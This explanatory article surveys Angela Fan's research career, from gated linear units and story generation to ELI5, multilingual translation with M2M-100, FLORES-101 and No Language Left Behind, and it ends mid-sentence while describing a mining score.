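# The research career of Angela Fan

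## Who is Angela Fan, and what is she known for?

Angela Fan is a machine-learning researcher who works on systems that write and translate text. Her documented career up to 2024 was at one company, Facebook (Meta since 2021), mostly in its fundamental research laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR). She began with programs that write stories and long answers, then moved on to translation among a hundred or more languages. Since 2023 she has been a co-author of work on Llama, Meta's family of large language models. In February 2026, her entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed 41 conference papers and seven journal articles. The newest item was a September 2025 preprint whose authors include OpenAI staff.

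### From statistics to research

Fan earned a bachelor's degree in statistics at Harvard, according to *Angela Fan*, a speaker biography from the Applied Machine Learning Days conference. In an interview with The Muse, a careers website, which Mercy University reprinted, she said she had entered college expecting to become a doctor or a nurse, and learned to program because it made data easier to handle. Facebook then hired her as a data scientist, and she soon applied to transfer to its AI research team. The reprint is undated, but in it Fan discusses an unfinished project on writing short stories from a premise. Her first paper on that subject came out in May 2018, so the interview probably took place shortly before then.

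The conference biographies skip the data-science job. AMLD's goes straight from Harvard to "research engineer", and NeurIPS's *Organizers* starts with the engineering post and the doctorate. In The Muse's *Here's What it's Like to Work on Ground-Breaking AI Projects at Meta* (2024), Fan again gave the fuller sequence of data scientist, research engineer and research scientist. The article calls her only "Angela F.", but the post, the projects and the Paris office all match. Both interviews are close to advertising (Facebook was a client of The Muse), which is a reason to discount their praise for the company but gives little reason to doubt the job titles.

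None of these accounts gives a firm date for her degree or her hiring. Fan had moved into research by December 2016, when she was second author of a paper on language modelling with Yann Dauphin, Michael Auli and David Grangier, all of FAIR. Her post as a research scientist is easier to date, because AMLD's biography lists her in that role at Meta's Paris laboratory, working on machine translation, and Facebook took the name Meta only on 28 October 2021, two days before she defended her doctorate. By March 2024 she had moved from Paris to New York and was working on Llama.

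In 2024 she was also one of four programme chairs of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, held in Vancouver that December. Programme chairs run the selection of papers. NeurIPS's *Organizing Committee* lists Fan's affiliation as Meta and the other three chairs as Ulrich Paquet of Google DeepMind, Jakub Tomczak of Eindhoven University of Technology and Cheng Zhang, also of Meta. Fan had earlier done similar work on a smaller scale, co-editing the proceedings of the 2021 International Conference on Natural Language Generation, held about a month before her defence, and those of three yearly workshops on simple and efficient language processing.

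### A French doctorate with a company laboratory

Fan defended her thesis, *Text Generation with and without Retrieval*, on 30 October 2021 at the Université de Lorraine. The title page lists Claire Gardent as director and Antoine Bordes and Chloé Braud as co-directors. On her web page, *Claire Gardent*, Gardent describes herself as a senior scientist of CNRS, the French national research centre, based at the LORIA computer science laboratory in Nancy. Braud is also a CNRS researcher. Bordes worked in Paris at FAIR, Facebook's AI research lab, so the company had a formal share in the supervision.

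FAIR's Paris laboratory has hosted doctoral students for the three years of their theses since 2015, alongside its research scientists and research engineers, according to the consultancy Asterès in *Les effets de Meta FAIR Paris sur le capital humain* (2025). Asterès' English companion note, *The effects of Meta FAIR on human capital* (2025), identifies the usual legal arrangement as CIFRE, an industrial doctorate scheme that France created in 1981. Under CIFRE, a company employs the student while a public laboratory supervises the research. It is unclear whether Fan held a CIFRE contract, but the roles in her doctorate were divided in a similar way. The university conferred the degree, a CNRS scientist directed the thesis, and FAIR provided a co-director and the industrial setting.

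LORIA also counted the results as its own. For a national evaluation of French laboratories, its language department put together a portfolio of seven documents, Loria's *Portfolio Department 4*, including a paper on dialogue by Fan, Gardent, Braud and Bordes. The portfolio also lists Facebook, Orange and Hugging Face among the industrial collaborators of Gardent's text-generation project. Fan's topics fitted the group's work. In Loria's *[AI Chair] Interview with Claire Gardent*, from February 2020, Gardent mentions five doctoral theses then in progress on text generation for dialogue, fact checking and the verbalisation of knowledge bases; Fan's thesis has chapters on the first two.

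Some biographies, including those from AMLD and NeurIPS, give "Inria Nancy" as the place of Fan's doctorate, while her thesis has LORIA on its title page. Both names refer to the same laboratory, a joint unit of CNRS, the Université de Lorraine and Inria, the national institute for digital science. LORIA is the better name because Fan's team there, Synalp, is affiliated with CNRS and the university but not with Inria.

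### Whom she worked with

Fan's co-authors changed as her subject did. Going by dblp's dates, she wrote mostly with Auli, Grangier, Dauphin and Mike Lewis from 2016 to 2019. She worked with Auli and Grangier on summaries whose length and style a user can control, with Lewis and Dauphin on generating stories, and with Auli, Grangier and five others on fairseq, a software toolkit for training models that turn one sequence into another.

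Fan's second group of collaborators centred on Jason Weston and Emily Dinan, who worked on conversation. Their first paper with Fan, in November 2018, was about a chatbot that consults Wikipedia. Later ones dealt with text adventure games and gender bias in dialogue, and the last appeared in 2020. Fan's doctoral papers overlap with this period. Her first with Gardent, Braud and Bordes came out in October 2019, and she and Gardent were still publishing together in 2022, after her defence. In the same years, she worked with Edouard Grave and Armand Joulin on making models smaller and more efficient. This work gets less attention than the rest of her research.

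Fan's largest group of co-authors came from her work on translation. Shruti Bhosale, Sergey Edunov and Holger Schwenk were among her co-authors on M2M-100, a 2020 model for translating directly between a hundred languages. Philipp Koehn and Francisco Guzmán joined them on No Language Left Behind, which extended the coverage to about two hundred in 2022. Some co-authors worked with her in more than one area. Auli, a co-author on her earliest FAIR paper, also worked on M2M-100, and Edunov worked with her on fairseq in 2019. Four of her co-authors on No Language Left Behind (Bhosale, Edunov, Cynthia Gao and Vedanuj Goswami) moved into large language models with her, as co-authors on the 2023 Llama 2 paper.

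### The best-known papers, and what a citation count can tell

The author lists of her best-known works, as dblp records them, grow from three or four names to several dozen.

| Work | First posted | Authors | Fan's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks | 2016 | 4 | 2nd |
| Hierarchical Neural Story Generation | 2018 | 3 | 1st |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 2018 | 6 | 4th |
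| fairseq | 2019 | 8 | 4th |
| ELI5: Long Form Question Answering | 2019 | 6 | 1st |
| Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation (M2M-100) | 2020 | 16 | 1st |
| No Language Left Behind | 2022 | 38 | 29th |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 68 | 62nd |

Citation counts for these papers vary considerably by source. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), by Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, had 1,091 citations by October 2025 according to the automated list Awesome LLM Papers, but 339 by June 2025 according to another, the Large Language Model Bible. Four months of new citations cannot plausibly explain a threefold gap, so the lists must use different indexes, and neither number is very reliable beyond its order of magnitude.

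Even an accurate citation count measures a paper's influence, not any one author's contribution. Llama 2 adds the same number to the profile of each of its 68 authors, whether they designed the training or helped with one evaluation, and many researchers cite it only because they used the model. A common correction is to divide citations by the number of authors. Using the higher count, the story paper has about 364 citations per author, and a paper with 68 authors would need roughly 24,700 citations to match that. But this method assumes that everyone contributed equally, and nobody outside the project knows whether they did.

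Author order is a much better guide to Fan's role on papers with few authors than on papers with many. On No Language Left Behind, the names after the first are in three alphabetical groups, and Fan is 29th largely because her surname starts with F and she is in the third group. On Llama 2, she is first in a closing group of seven names that follows one long, nearly alphabetical list. Closing groups like this often hold the people who led a project, though the order alone doesn't establish what any of them did. Order can be unclear on short lists too. A 2020 preprint on compressing models lists Fan first and Pierre Stock second, and the 2021 conference version reverses them. Her place on the paper for BLOOM, an open multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters, is more informative, because the paper has hundreds of authors and Fan is second among them in Synalp's publication list.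 dblp omits the paper from her entry, so a tally based on dblp would miss it.

### Terms that recur in her work

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. After "see you", it should assign a high probability to "tomorrow" and a very low one to "carburettor". Multiplying the probabilities of each successive word in a sentence gives the probability of the sentence, and repeatedly picking a likely next word produces new text. In her thesis, Fan gives the example of a messaging app that suggests the next word.

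An encoder-decoder is a network with an encoder, which turns an input text into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which writes an output text from them. In her interview with The Muse, Fan described a model that reads a French sentence and writes its English translation. The same design can handle many languages at once. Gardent's lecture slides from Loria (2024) describe a single model in which a marker in front of each input sets the language the decoder writes in.

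Retrieval means fetching relevant documents for a model to use while it writes. In a sample conversation in LORIA's portfolio, a person asks a chatbot about its favourite Disney film. The system fetches a Wikipedia sentence that mentions *The Incredibles*, and the chatbot names that film. The sample also shows how retrieval can go wrong. The chatbot first correctly dates *Toy Story* to 1995, then gives the date as 1999 after fetching a sentence about *Toy Story 2*.

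Translation systems learn from parallel text, which is sentences paired with their translations. Sakayo, Fan and Seknewna (2023) built the first such collection for French and Ngambay, a language of Chad, in *Ngambay-French Neural Machine Translation*. Ngambay is a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text and especially little parallel text. A low-resource language can still have many speakers. Adelani, Alabi, Fan and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* that many widely spoken languages are poorly represented on the web.

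BLEU, the standard automatic score for translations, measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the system writes "the cat lay on the mat". Five of the six single words match, as do three of the five two-word sequences and one of the four three-word sequences, but none of the three four-word sequences. Standard BLEU multiplies the four fractions together and takes the fourth root, with a penalty for translations that are too short. One zero therefore makes the whole score zero, even for a translation most readers would call nearly right. Researchers avoid this problem by computing BLEU over a whole test set, but the score still has a deeper weakness, which is that it rewards resemblance to one particular wording. Fan co-authored *RQUGE* (Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues, 2023), which criticizes BLEU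 and similar scores for marking down perfectly valid machine-written questions that don't look like the reference.

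## What did she contribute to text generation?

### The gated linear unit

The piece of Fan's early work in widest use today is a single line of algebra. In 2016 most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, so each step has to wait for the last. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, used convolutions instead, which compute every position at once from a fixed window of preceding words. Each layer contained a new component, the gated linear unit (GLU):

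$$h(X) = (XW + b) \otimes \sigma(XV + c)$$

Here X is the layer's input, W and V are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. The sigmoid function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and ⊗ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The first bracket computes a value, and the gate, which is σ applied to the second bracket, determines how much of that value passes on. For example, with a single input of 2, W = 1.5 and b = 0, the first bracket gives 3. If V = 2 and c = 0, the gate is σ(4), about 0.98, and the output is about 2.95. If V = −2 instead, the gate is σ(−4), about 0.02, and the output is about 0.05.

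The first bracket has no squashing function, which helps with training. During training, a correction passes backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by the slope of its functions. A rival gate from the same year applied tanh to the first bracket. At a value of 3, tanh has a slope of about 0.01, so almost all of the correction on that path vanishes in one layer. The GLU instead multiplies the same correction by the gate's value, which is 0.98 in the first example.

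Dauphin and colleagues measured the result in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among (lower is better). On a benchmark of about a billion words, their convolutional network reached 38.1 on one GPU, compared with 39.8 for a similar recurrent network. A much larger recurrent network still beat their best model, 30.6 to 31.9, but it took three weeks to train on 32 GPUs, while theirs took two weeks on eight. The convolutional network's advantage in speed was clearer, since at equal perplexity it could process a single text about 20 times as fast as a recurrent one.

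Convolutional language models soon gave way to the Transformer, the architecture of most current language models, in which each position can draw directly on every earlier one. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) put the gate into the Transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. The variant called SwiGLU uses Swish, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid. With model size and computation held equal, the logarithm of perplexity fell from 1.677 for the standard layer to 1.663 with the original GLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU, so the original accounts for about a third of the improvement. A version with no squashing function scored 1.648, which suggests that the multiplication matters more than the sigmoid. Shazeer had no explanation for the gains and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is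 in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood.

Meta's first Llama model adopted SwiGLU, and *LLaMA* (2023) credits Shazeer and Google's PaLM model for it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the same function. An idea from Fan's first FAIR paper thus reached Llama through Google, independently of her later work on Llama. SwiGLU is now close to standard, and *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3 and Mistral among the other models that use it.

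Her other early contribution to the field's shared tools was fairseq, an open-source toolkit. *fairseq* (2019) lists translation, summarization and language modelling as its main uses. Fan used it for her own story and question-answering systems. Meta later released a successor, fairseq2, which *SeamlessM4T* (2023) describes.

### Stories from a premise

Choosing one word after another is a poor way to plan a story, so in a 2018 paper Fan and colleagues split story generation into two steps. A gated convolutional language model first wrote a premise, and an encoder-decoder then turned it into a story. For this work, they collected 303,358 stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories. The premises average 28 words and the stories about 735.

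The encoder-decoder tended to make little use of the premise. Predicting a word from the few before it is much easier than working out how it relates to a premise several paragraphs back, so training favored the easier task. To address this, Fan and colleagues built a fusion model. They trained one encoder-decoder, froze it, and trained a second with access to the first one's internal vectors and a learned gate to weight the two. Since the first network already supplied grammar and common words, the second could improve mainly by learning what the first lacked. In a story from the premise "Gates of Hell", the gate favored the frozen network for punctuation and ordinary words and the new one for words like "horned" and "robe". Judges who had to match stories to their premises did 7% better with fusion. Averaging two separately trained networks brought no such gain.

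The system also needed a rule for choosing words. Beam search, the usual method in translation, keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones, but on stories it produced short, generic sentences. Sampling from the whole vocabulary can produce absurd words. If such words hold even 1% of the probability at each step, a 150-word story has a 78% chance of containing at least one. Fan and colleagues used top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable words, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those words. Their story system used k = 10. As a smaller example, suppose that after "the knight drew his" a model gives "sword" 0.50, "blade" 0.20 and "bow" 0.10, with the other 0.20 spread over thousands of words. With k = 3, those three words get 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and all others get 0.

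Top-k sampling spread quickly, though Fan's paper is one of three sources that *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) cites for it. The same paper points out that a fixed k admits too many words in some contexts and too few in others. Only one word is sensible after "once upon a", but k = 10 admits nine more. Hundreds of words could follow "she opened the door and saw a", and the same setting discards nearly all of them. The paper's alternative, nucleus sampling, keeps as many of the most likely words as it takes to reach a set share of the probability. *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) compared the two on stories and found nucleus sampling generally preferable, although its stories often wandered off topic, while some top-k stories stayed on topic but were dull. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and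 colleagues gave a theoretical justification, proving that cutting off words below a probability threshold can guarantee that every word drawn is a genuinely possible one.

In a blind test with 400 pairs of stories and five judges per pair, judges preferred the two-stage system 67% of the time. This doesn't isolate the value of writing a premise first, because the two-stage system also used fusion and the other system was a plain language model. The test stories were also only 150 words long, about a fifth of the human average, so the judges were in effect comparing openings. Fan and colleagues acknowledged that many machine-written premises started with "the man" and that the stories repeated themselves. In one printed sample about a coming storm, a woman's hands, fingers and lips all shake within a few lines.

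### ELI5 and its critics

Fan also worked on generating explanations, which, unlike stories, can be false. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) collects 272,000 questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, such as how jellyfish function without brains, each with its highest-voted answer. The answers average 130 words, while those in most earlier datasets were a phrase or a sentence. For each question, the researchers also found the 100 most relevant pages in a web archive, about 200,000 words, and cut them down to a support document of about 860 words. They chose sentences by TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. In a sample of 500 questions, 65% of the support documents contained the complete answer.

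The researchers compared a system that copied sentences from the support document with several that wrote their own. The best of these was an encoder-decoder also trained on related tasks, such as filling in masked words. It scored 28.9 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, against 23.5 for copying. Raters still preferred the human answer in over 86% of cases according to the paper's abstract, or at least 85.5% according to its results section. When the researchers themselves checked answers against the support documents, they found only 19% of the best model's answers fully accurate, compared with 40% of the copied ones. The model stayed on the question more often than the copying system, but it also added false sentences.

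In the paper, a plain encoder-decoder scored 28.3 on ROUGE-1 both with and without the support document, a result that looks more important now than it did then. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, followed up this kind of result with their own system, which topped the public ELI5 leaderboard. When they replaced its retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia, its ROUGE-L score (a related measure, based on the longest shared sequence) fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. Human raters also showed little preference. With one setting, 40% preferred the answers from real retrieval and 33% preferred those from random passages, and with another setting the order reversed.

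Krishna and colleagues traced part of the problem to repeated questions. They sampled 300 validation questions from KILT, a later benchmark that repackaged ELI5, and found that 81% had a paraphrase in the training data, so a system could often do well by repeating an answer from training. Fan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by choosing test questions with no close TF-IDF match, but TF-IDF measures only shared words, so it would rate "Why is the sky blue?" and "What gives the daytime sky its colour?" as dissimilar. Krishna and colleagues didn't check the original test set for paraphrases. The scoring was also easy to game, since copying the question five times earned a higher ROUGE-L on the validation set than two published retrieval systems did.

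Models probably ignored the documents for a simpler reason. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) notes that people wrote the ELI5 answers independently and that researchers paired them with evidence afterwards. A model trained to imitate such answers gains little from reading the evidence. These criticisms weaken ELI5 as a test of whether a system uses its sources, but they don't weaken the 86% figure, since remembered answers could only have helped the machines. *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021), by Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues, worked on all three problems: the overlap, the scoring and the neglect of sources.

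### The thesis

Fan organized her thesis around two gaps in text generation. Most research was in English, and most systems had no good way to look things up. The first half covers generation without retrieval, including a system that simplifies sentences in English, French and Spanish, and models that generate text from meaning graphs. One such graph, an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), records who did what to whom without fixing the wording, so "the cat chased the mouse" and "the mouse was chased by the cat" share one graph. Experts had annotated these graphs for English, and nearly all earlier systems turned them back into English. Fan and Gardent's *Multilingual AMR-to-Text Generation* (2020) presents models that write in 21 languages from the same English graph. The training graphs were machine-made. To address this limitation, *Smelting Gold and Silver for Improved Multilingual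 AMR-to-Text Generation* (2021) added expert-made ones.

The second half adds retrieval from increasingly large sources, beginning with single documents for fact checking. *Augmenting Transformers with KNN-Based Composite Memory for Dialog* (Fan, Gardent and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot that retrieves from memory by nearest-neighbour search. The system converts each stored sentence once into a fixed vector. A small trained network maps the current conversation into the same space, the system fetches the five closest entries, and gates weight each source. One memory held Wikipedia sentences and another held about 170,000 lines from earlier human conversations, so the chatbot could take facts from the first and phrasing from the second. In the Disney conversation described earlier, it fetched a line calling kiteboarding "one of my favorite activities" and produced a similar sentence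 about *The Incredibles*.

On familiar topics, the system's replies scored 25.9 for word overlap with human replies, compared with 18.9 for the best earlier system that wrote its own text. On new topics the lead was smaller, at 22.3 to 17.9. Human judges found the system more coherent than an earlier one that also wrote its own text, but mostly saw no significant difference between it and chatbots that reuse human-written lines.

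Questions that need the open web posed a problem of length, because the models of the time could read only a few thousand words at best. Fan, Gardent and colleagues (2019), in *Using Local Knowledge Graph Construction to Scale Seq2Seq Models to Multi-Document Inputs*, compressed the search results for each question into a small graph. Their method has four steps:

1. Software breaks each sentence into triples, such as (Albert Einstein, won, the Nobel Prize), and works out that "he" in the next sentence is also Einstein.
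2. It merges entries that match, so ten pages repeating one fact yield a single link with a higher weight.
3. It drops triples that have little to do with the question.
4. It writes the graph out as a sequence, starting from the heaviest entry, for an ordinary encoder-decoder to read.

On ELI5 this shrank about 200,000 words to about 10,000. The full graph lacked only 8.7% of the words in the human answer, while the 850-word extract from the original paper lacked 38%. Most of that advantage comes from the graph's greater length, since its first 850 words lacked 35%. ROUGE-1 rose by about one point, which means little after Krishna's criticism. Human evaluation provides better evidence, with raters preferring the graph-based answers 57.4% of the time, a modest but statistically significant lead.

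### Wikipedia biographies and gender bias

The most ambitious system in the thesis wrote whole encyclopedia articles. In *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, Fan and Gardent (2022) gave the system a person's name, an occupation and a section heading. It used all three to search the web, picked about 40 relevant sentences, wrote the section, and then generated the next heading. It cached the previous section's internal states to help avoid repetition. At the end of each section, it cited the pages the retrieved sentences came from. The system did not check that its text followed from those pages, so a cited section could still be inaccurate.

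Fan and Gardent studied what happens to generated text when the web has little information about its subject. Volunteers who write missing biographies of women for Wikipedia had named thin online evidence as a major obstacle, and Donna Strickland had no article before her Nobel Prize in physics. Fan and Gardent therefore assembled 1,527 existing biographies of women. The web pages found for these women shared 24.9% of their words with the articles, compared with 39.8% for a general sample of biographies. The generated text was worse where the evidence was thinner. In the ROUGE-L scores below, the baseline model reads the first thousand words of the search results.

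| Biographies | Baseline | Full system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sample | 19.0 | 21.8 | 2.8 |
| Women | 17.4 | 19.3 | 1.9 |
| Women in science | 18.2 | 19.7 | 1.5 |
| Women in Asia | 16.7 | 18.4 | 1.7 |
| Women in Africa | 16.4 | 17.3 | 0.9 |

The better system helped every group, but it helped women in Africa least, and the gap between their scores and those of the general sample widened from 2.6 points to 4.5. Better retrieval can do little when few sources exist. The comparison is imperfect because the general sample also includes women and its articles are longer. Extra training on other women's biographies raised scores by about half a point for the groups in Asia and Africa.

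The factual results were poor. Annotators compared 100 generated sections with the real articles and found that 68% of the generated information was absent from the article, while 71% of the article's information was absent from the generated text. They could confirm 17% of the added material in the web evidence, so more than half of what the system wrote had no support from either source. The true rate of invention was probably lower, because the annotators counted partly supported sentences as unsupported. For example, they rejected "born in Chicago in 1968" if the article gave only the city. Fan and Gardent advised against using any text generator on Wikipedia at that stage, but hoped that human editors might one day start from such drafts.

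Fan had worked on gender bias before, with Dinan, Weston and others. Their *Queens are Powerful too* (2019) is about reducing it in the text that dialogue systems produce, and a 2020 paper by an overlapping group is about classifying it along several dimensions. Fan and Gardent distinguish bias in coverage from bias in wording, such as articles about women that dwell on a husband's career. They say their biography system does not address bias in wording.

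### What large pretrained models changed

These systems date from a period when researchers built a separate model for each task, and Fan's papers show that period ending. The 2018 story system was trained only on forum stories. The 2020 chatbot was first trained on 250 million Reddit comments, and the 2022 biography writer started from BART, a general-purpose encoder-decoder already trained on a large body of text. Today one large model can tell stories, answer questions and draft biographies from a written instruction. Researchers also use language models for routine tasks in their own work. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) gives a language model a definition and a few examples to sort questions that need a long answer from those that don't, without training it specially for the task.

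Some of Fan's engineering also worked around limits that have since eased. BART could read only 1,024 word pieces at a time, so the biography system chose 40 sentences carefully, and the knowledge graphs compressed a hundred web pages into a small space. Current models can often read the pages directly. They also store far more knowledge in their weights, and Krishna and colleagues suggested in 2021 that retrieval might matter less for such models. Judging long answers is still difficult. *LFQA-HP-1M* collects human preferences between them, the kind of evidence Fan and colleagues relied on in 2019.

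## How did she help machine translation move beyond English?

### Translating by way of English

Most parallel text has English on one side, so developers long built translation systems mainly between English and one other language. To translate Spanish into French, a program would first translate the Spanish into English and then the English into French, a method known as pivoting. Details that English doesn't mark are lost along the way. "Mi amiga está cansada" means that a female friend is tired, but the English "My friend is tired" doesn't show the friend's sex. The French may well come out as "Mon ami est fatigué", which refers to a man, even though "Mon amie est fatiguée" would have kept the distinction. Mistakes in the English translation also carry over into the French.

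A multilingual model trained only on pairs that include English can still translate directly between two other languages, but the results tended to be worse than translating through English. In *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation*, Fan, Bhosale and colleagues (2020) trained a model on direct pairs instead. The model, M2M-100, covers 100 languages and therefore 9,900 directions, counting Spanish to French and French to Spanish separately. A footnote on contributions lists Fan under data mining, scaling, experimental design and writing, and she is the only author in all four groups.

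### Finding 7.5 billion sentence pairs

Nobody had large collections of parallel text for most of these pairs, so the researchers mined it from the web:

1. Software sorts a huge collection of web text by language.
2. A network called LASER turns each sentence into a vector, placing sentences with similar meanings close together whatever their language.
3. A search looks for close neighbours across two languages and treats the best matches as translations.
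4. Filters throw out suspicious pairs, such as those where one sentence is more than three times as long as the other, along with any sentence that appears in a test set.

The work extended two existing mining projects. CCMatrix compares every sentence in one language with every sentence in another. CCAligned looks for web pages that seem to be translations of each other and compares sentences only within those pages, which is much faster.

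Mining all 4,950 possible language pairs would still have taken too much computing. Fan and colleagues sorted the languages into 14 groups, mostly by family and sometimes by geography, and mined every pair within a group. They also chose one to three "bridge" languages per group, usually those with the most text, such as Hindi, Bengali and Tamil for the languages of India. They mined the 26 bridge languages against each other, and all the languages against English. This left out pairs like Icelandic and Chinese, which would have yielded little text. They collected 7.5 billion sentence pairs covering 2,200 translation directions.

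In a test that left out 80% of the pairs, the grouping added only about one BLEU point. Models trained on the bridge selection averaged 17.2 BLEU, and models trained on a random selection averaged 11.9. Most of that gap came from the English pairs, since a random selection that kept all of them reached 16.3.

For directions with little or no mined text, the researchers used back-translation. To improve French-to-Wolof translation, for example, they would have an existing model translate real Wolof sentences into French, then train on the resulting pairs. The French may be clumsy, but the model learns to write Wolof from real sentences. They did this for 100 directions that had scored between 2 and 10 BLEU, half of which had no mined text, and scores almost always rose.

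The data was still very uneven, and a model trained on it unchanged would have had little training in the smaller languages. A standard remedy is to raise each language's share of the data to the power 1/5, so that a language with 1,000 times as many sentences as another comes up only about four times as often. Fan and colleagues adapted this to data in which every sentence belongs to a pair of languages, which raised the BLEU score by another half point.

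### One model for 9,900 directions

Languages in a shared model have to split its limited capacity. Enlarging the model from 1.2 billion to 12 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) raised the average BLEU score from 17.5 to 18.6, but slowed training to less than a tenth of the speed. The researchers therefore tried adding language-specific layers to the decoder. Each of the 28 languages with over 100 million sentences got its own layer, and the rest shared 18 more, grouped mostly by shared vocabulary. During training, the researchers sent some sentences to a randomly chosen layer so that languages such as Ukrainian could still benefit from the large amount of Russian data.

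With six such layers, a 10-billion-parameter model averaged 19.2 BLEU and trained about seven times as fast as the 12-billion-parameter model. The gain was in languages with plenty of data, but on low-resource pairs the ordinary 12-billion-parameter model still scored higher, at 11.8 BLEU to 10.5. The final system combined the two approaches and had 15.4 billion parameters.

The clearest evidence for direct training comes from a smaller experiment that used one 1.2-billion-parameter design and changed only the data. The table gives average BLEU, with separate single-direction models as a baseline.

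| Training | Into English | Out of English | Between other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model per direction | 27.9 | 24.5 | 8.3 |
| English pairs only, translating directly | 31.0 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| English pairs only, pivoting | – | – | 10.4 |
| Direct pairs included | 31.2 | 24.1 | 15.9 |

The paper's model scored 15.9 BLEU, 5.5 points higher than pivoting. That is a large gain, and a gap of 4.3 points remained when both models had seen the same amount of data. The abstract reports a gain of more than 10 points, but this is relative to a method that scored 5.7. Few people would have chosen that method, since pivoting did much better.

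*How Far can 100 Samples Go?* (2024) casts some doubt on whether all that mining was necessary. Models with English-only training often produce output in the wrong language, which is part of why they translate poorly between other languages. The study reports that further training on a single example almost eliminates this problem, and that training on a small random set of directions brings translation between other languages close to the study's upper bound. M2M-100's gains were real, but many of them may have been possible with much less data.

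Translation quality varied widely by language pair. M2M-100 scored 20.8 from Arabic to French but 1.2 from Sesotho to Zulu, which is close to useless. Human judges rated its accuracy in 20 directions that didn't involve English. Most averages fell between 8.5 and 9.5 out of 10, and French to Wolof scored lowest. Each judge saw only 50 translations, so the check was fairly small. M2M-100 also averaged 31.9 BLEU in 18 directions from the WMT translation competition, compared with 30.0 for published systems. Those systems were trained on different data, so the comparison is better evidence of the model's overall quality than of the value of direct pairs.

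### A test for any pair of languages

Fan and colleagues had to assemble their test data from seven sources, including TED talks and South African government documents, so scores for different language pairs were hardly comparable. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021), with Fan as the last of ten authors, built a common test in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*. They took 3,001 sentences from English-language news, children's books and travel guides on Wikimedia sites and had professionals translate each one into 101 languages.

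Every sentence is available in all 101 languages, so researchers can test translation between any two. To test Xhosa to Zulu, a researcher gives the system the Xhosa sentences and compares its output with the Zulu versions, without having to find a translator who knows both languages. About a hundred translation jobs cover 101 × 100 = 10,100 directions.

The main problem in production was that some translators copied from online translation engines, against instructions. Goyal and colleagues flagged a sentence if it overlapped heavily with one engine's output and much less with another's, and sent a language's translations back if more than 10% of the sentences looked copied. A separate agency then graded the work, and a language needed 90 out of 100 to be included. Forty-five languages needed re-translation.

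BLEU also needed fixing. It counts matching words, so the score depends on how software splits a text into words. Finer splitting can inflate the score, and some languages, such as Burmese and Khmer, don't put spaces between words. The FLORES-101 team therefore trained one splitter on all the languages and named the resulting score spBLEU. This made comparisons fairer, but it didn't make the scores right for every language. For Chinese and Hindi, spBLEU ranked systems almost exactly as BLEU with a specialized splitter did (a correlation of 0.99), but for Tamil the correlation was only 0.41.

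An extended M2M-100 with 615 million parameters averaged 27.3 spBLEU when translating between the languages with the most data and 1.6 between those with the least. It also did worse translating into low-data languages than out of them, scoring 4.3 from the languages with the most data into those with the least and 9.1 in the other direction.

Every sentence in FLORES-101 was originally written in English, which is an awkward limitation for a benchmark meant to help translation move beyond English. If the original is "My friend is tired", the Spanish translator might make the friend female and the French translator might make the friend male. A system that translated directly from Spanish to French and correctly kept the friend female would then lose points. The benchmark is therefore poorly suited to measuring one of the main advantages of direct translation. About half the sentences also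 concern travel, so a good score is weak evidence that a system can translate medical advice or everyday chat well.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledged that translated source sentences have their own peculiarities. They expected these to have only a marginal effect for low-resource languages, where systems still made severe mistakes, and thought testing pairs like Xhosa and Zulu was well worth the risk. That was reasonable in 2021, but the argument gets weaker as the systems improve.

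### No Language Left Behind

The next project doubled the coverage to about 200 languages, three quarters of them low-resource. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes it at length, and *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter account in *Nature*. Although Fan is 29th in the author list, the 2022 contribution statement lists her as "research and project lead", responsible for the research direction of the entire project. She was also the corresponding author. Schwenk led the research on data, and Bhosale and Goswami led the research on modelling.

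Mining text in a rare language starts with recognizing the language, which is difficult. If a program mistakes one English sentence in 10,000 for Minangkabau, a language of Sumatra, a billion English sentences will produce 100,000 false Minangkabau ones, possibly more than the real ones. The team trained a new classifier on short sequences of letters and added handwritten rules. On 95 languages, it scored 98.5 out of 100, compared with 97.0 for CLD3, a widely available tool.

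LASER, the network behind the earlier mining, did not cover most of the new languages. Retraining it to add languages would have meant converting billions of sentences again. The team instead kept LASER as a "teacher" and trained separate "student" networks to give each sentence in a new language the same position that the teacher gave its translation. This worked for 148 languages and produced more than 1.1 billion new sentence pairs.

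Closeness alone is a poor test of translation, because some sentences sit close to a great many others. The mining score therefore divides the closeness of two sentences by the average closeness of each to its nearest neighbours in the other language:

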